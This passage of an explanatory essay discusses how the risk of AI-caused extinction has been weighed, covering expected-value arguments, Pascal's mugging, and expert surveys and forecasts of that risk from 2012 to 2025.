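Even a probability of one in a million would not settle the argument in the sceptics' favour, because so many lives are at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of seven billion deaths is 7,000 deaths on average. Suppose a $1 million gift to AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, while the same gift to a health charity would save one life for every $5,000, or 200 in all. The gift to AI safety looks 35 times better.

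But if the reduction is one in a billion, the gift saves seven lives on average and the health charity is far better. Nobody in 2012 had evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, so Karnofsky wanted high confidence in such a figure before he would act on it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting asteroids and craters, but the figure for an AI charity came from a chain of judgements, any of which might be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

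Bostrom's concern for future generations makes the expected loss from extinction even larger. If extinction would also prevent a thousand later generations of seven billion people each, lowering its probability by even one in a billion is worth 7,000 lives on average. With enough future people, almost any probability above zero will outweigh every ordinary good cause. Some see this as a reason to take extinction very seriously, while others see it as a sign that the method no longer works.

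The second group can point to a puzzle that Yudkowsky himself named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginable number of lives in return. You can't be certain that he is lying, so if you multiply the number of lives by the chance that he is telling the truth, you should pay whenever he promises a large enough number. Hardly anyone thinks you should, but it is hard to state a rule for refusing the mugger that still lets people insure against rare disasters.

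Trying to reduce the risk could also increase it. Legg told Kruel that much more money was needed to deal with the risks of AI, but that simply throwing money at them might make things worse. He also feared that governments and large companies might start an arms race once they took the danger seriously. If a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of hastening it, multiplying those chances by seven billion lives doesn't show whether to donate.

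Most people on the worried side did not think their case relied on tiny chances. At 5%, extinction by AI would be about as likely as rolling double five or double six with two dice, and no sensible government would ignore that. So for people who accepted something like the survey figures, the puzzle about muggers did not apply. They still had to show that a particular project would reduce the risk, and Karnofsky's main complaint about the Institute was that it had not shown this.

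### Surveys and forecasts since 2012

Larger surveys of AI researchers relied less on conference audiences, but the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but the same chance that every job would be automated within 120 years. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should have been much closer. The researchers also expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, which language models did several years earlier.

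AI Impacts noted that researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Yet more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. The survey's figure for outcomes about as bad as extinction was 5%, the same as at the 2008 Oxford conference. AI Impacts thought the figure deserved special attention but acknowledged that it might be a "misuse of small probabilities". Someone who thinks an event is unlikely but has never had to choose between 5% and 0.05% may write 5% because it looks small.

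AI Impacts later surveyed thousands of published AI researchers. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, though a catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone.

In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a forecasting tournament on the main risks to humanity. The participants included superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The institute found large disagreements between subject experts and general forecasters. The superforecasters' record does not settle who was right, because there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to forecasts many decades ahead.

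Individual researchers also gave very different estimates. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from October 2025, cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance within three decades. Three of the five other experts it asked said AI was not an existential risk. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 10% over 15 years, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Jacob Hilton, who works on AI alignment theory, put it at 1–10% by 2100 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*.

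These figures are further apart than they look, because the deadlines differ. If Krakovna's 10% applied to every 15-year period, the chance over 75 years would be about 41%, at least four times Hilton's. The gap would be smaller if Krakovna expects most of the danger to come early, as she may well do. She based about 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples from real systems, so even a specialist's estimate in the 2020s rested largely on the kind of reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom had offered.

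*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives an even wider range, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. It also reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. That is a reason to give their reassurance less weight. But people who study AI safety have often chosen the subject because they were already worried, so their alarm should get less weight too.

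Agreement between surveys may not be independent evidence, because Bostrom helped run all three of the Oxford surveys and the people who went to such conferences had often read the same few authors. Agreement between groups that differ in training and interests is better evidence. In 2012–13 the AGI researchers and the most cited authors roughly agreed about dates, but not about danger.

People with similar training have drawn different conclusions from the available evidence, which makes confidence at either extreme hard to justify, though LeCun or Yampolskiy could still be right. Opinion was already divided in the early 1970s, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

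Part of the disagreement may be about timing. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups disagreed strongly about the danger in this century. But when they estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.
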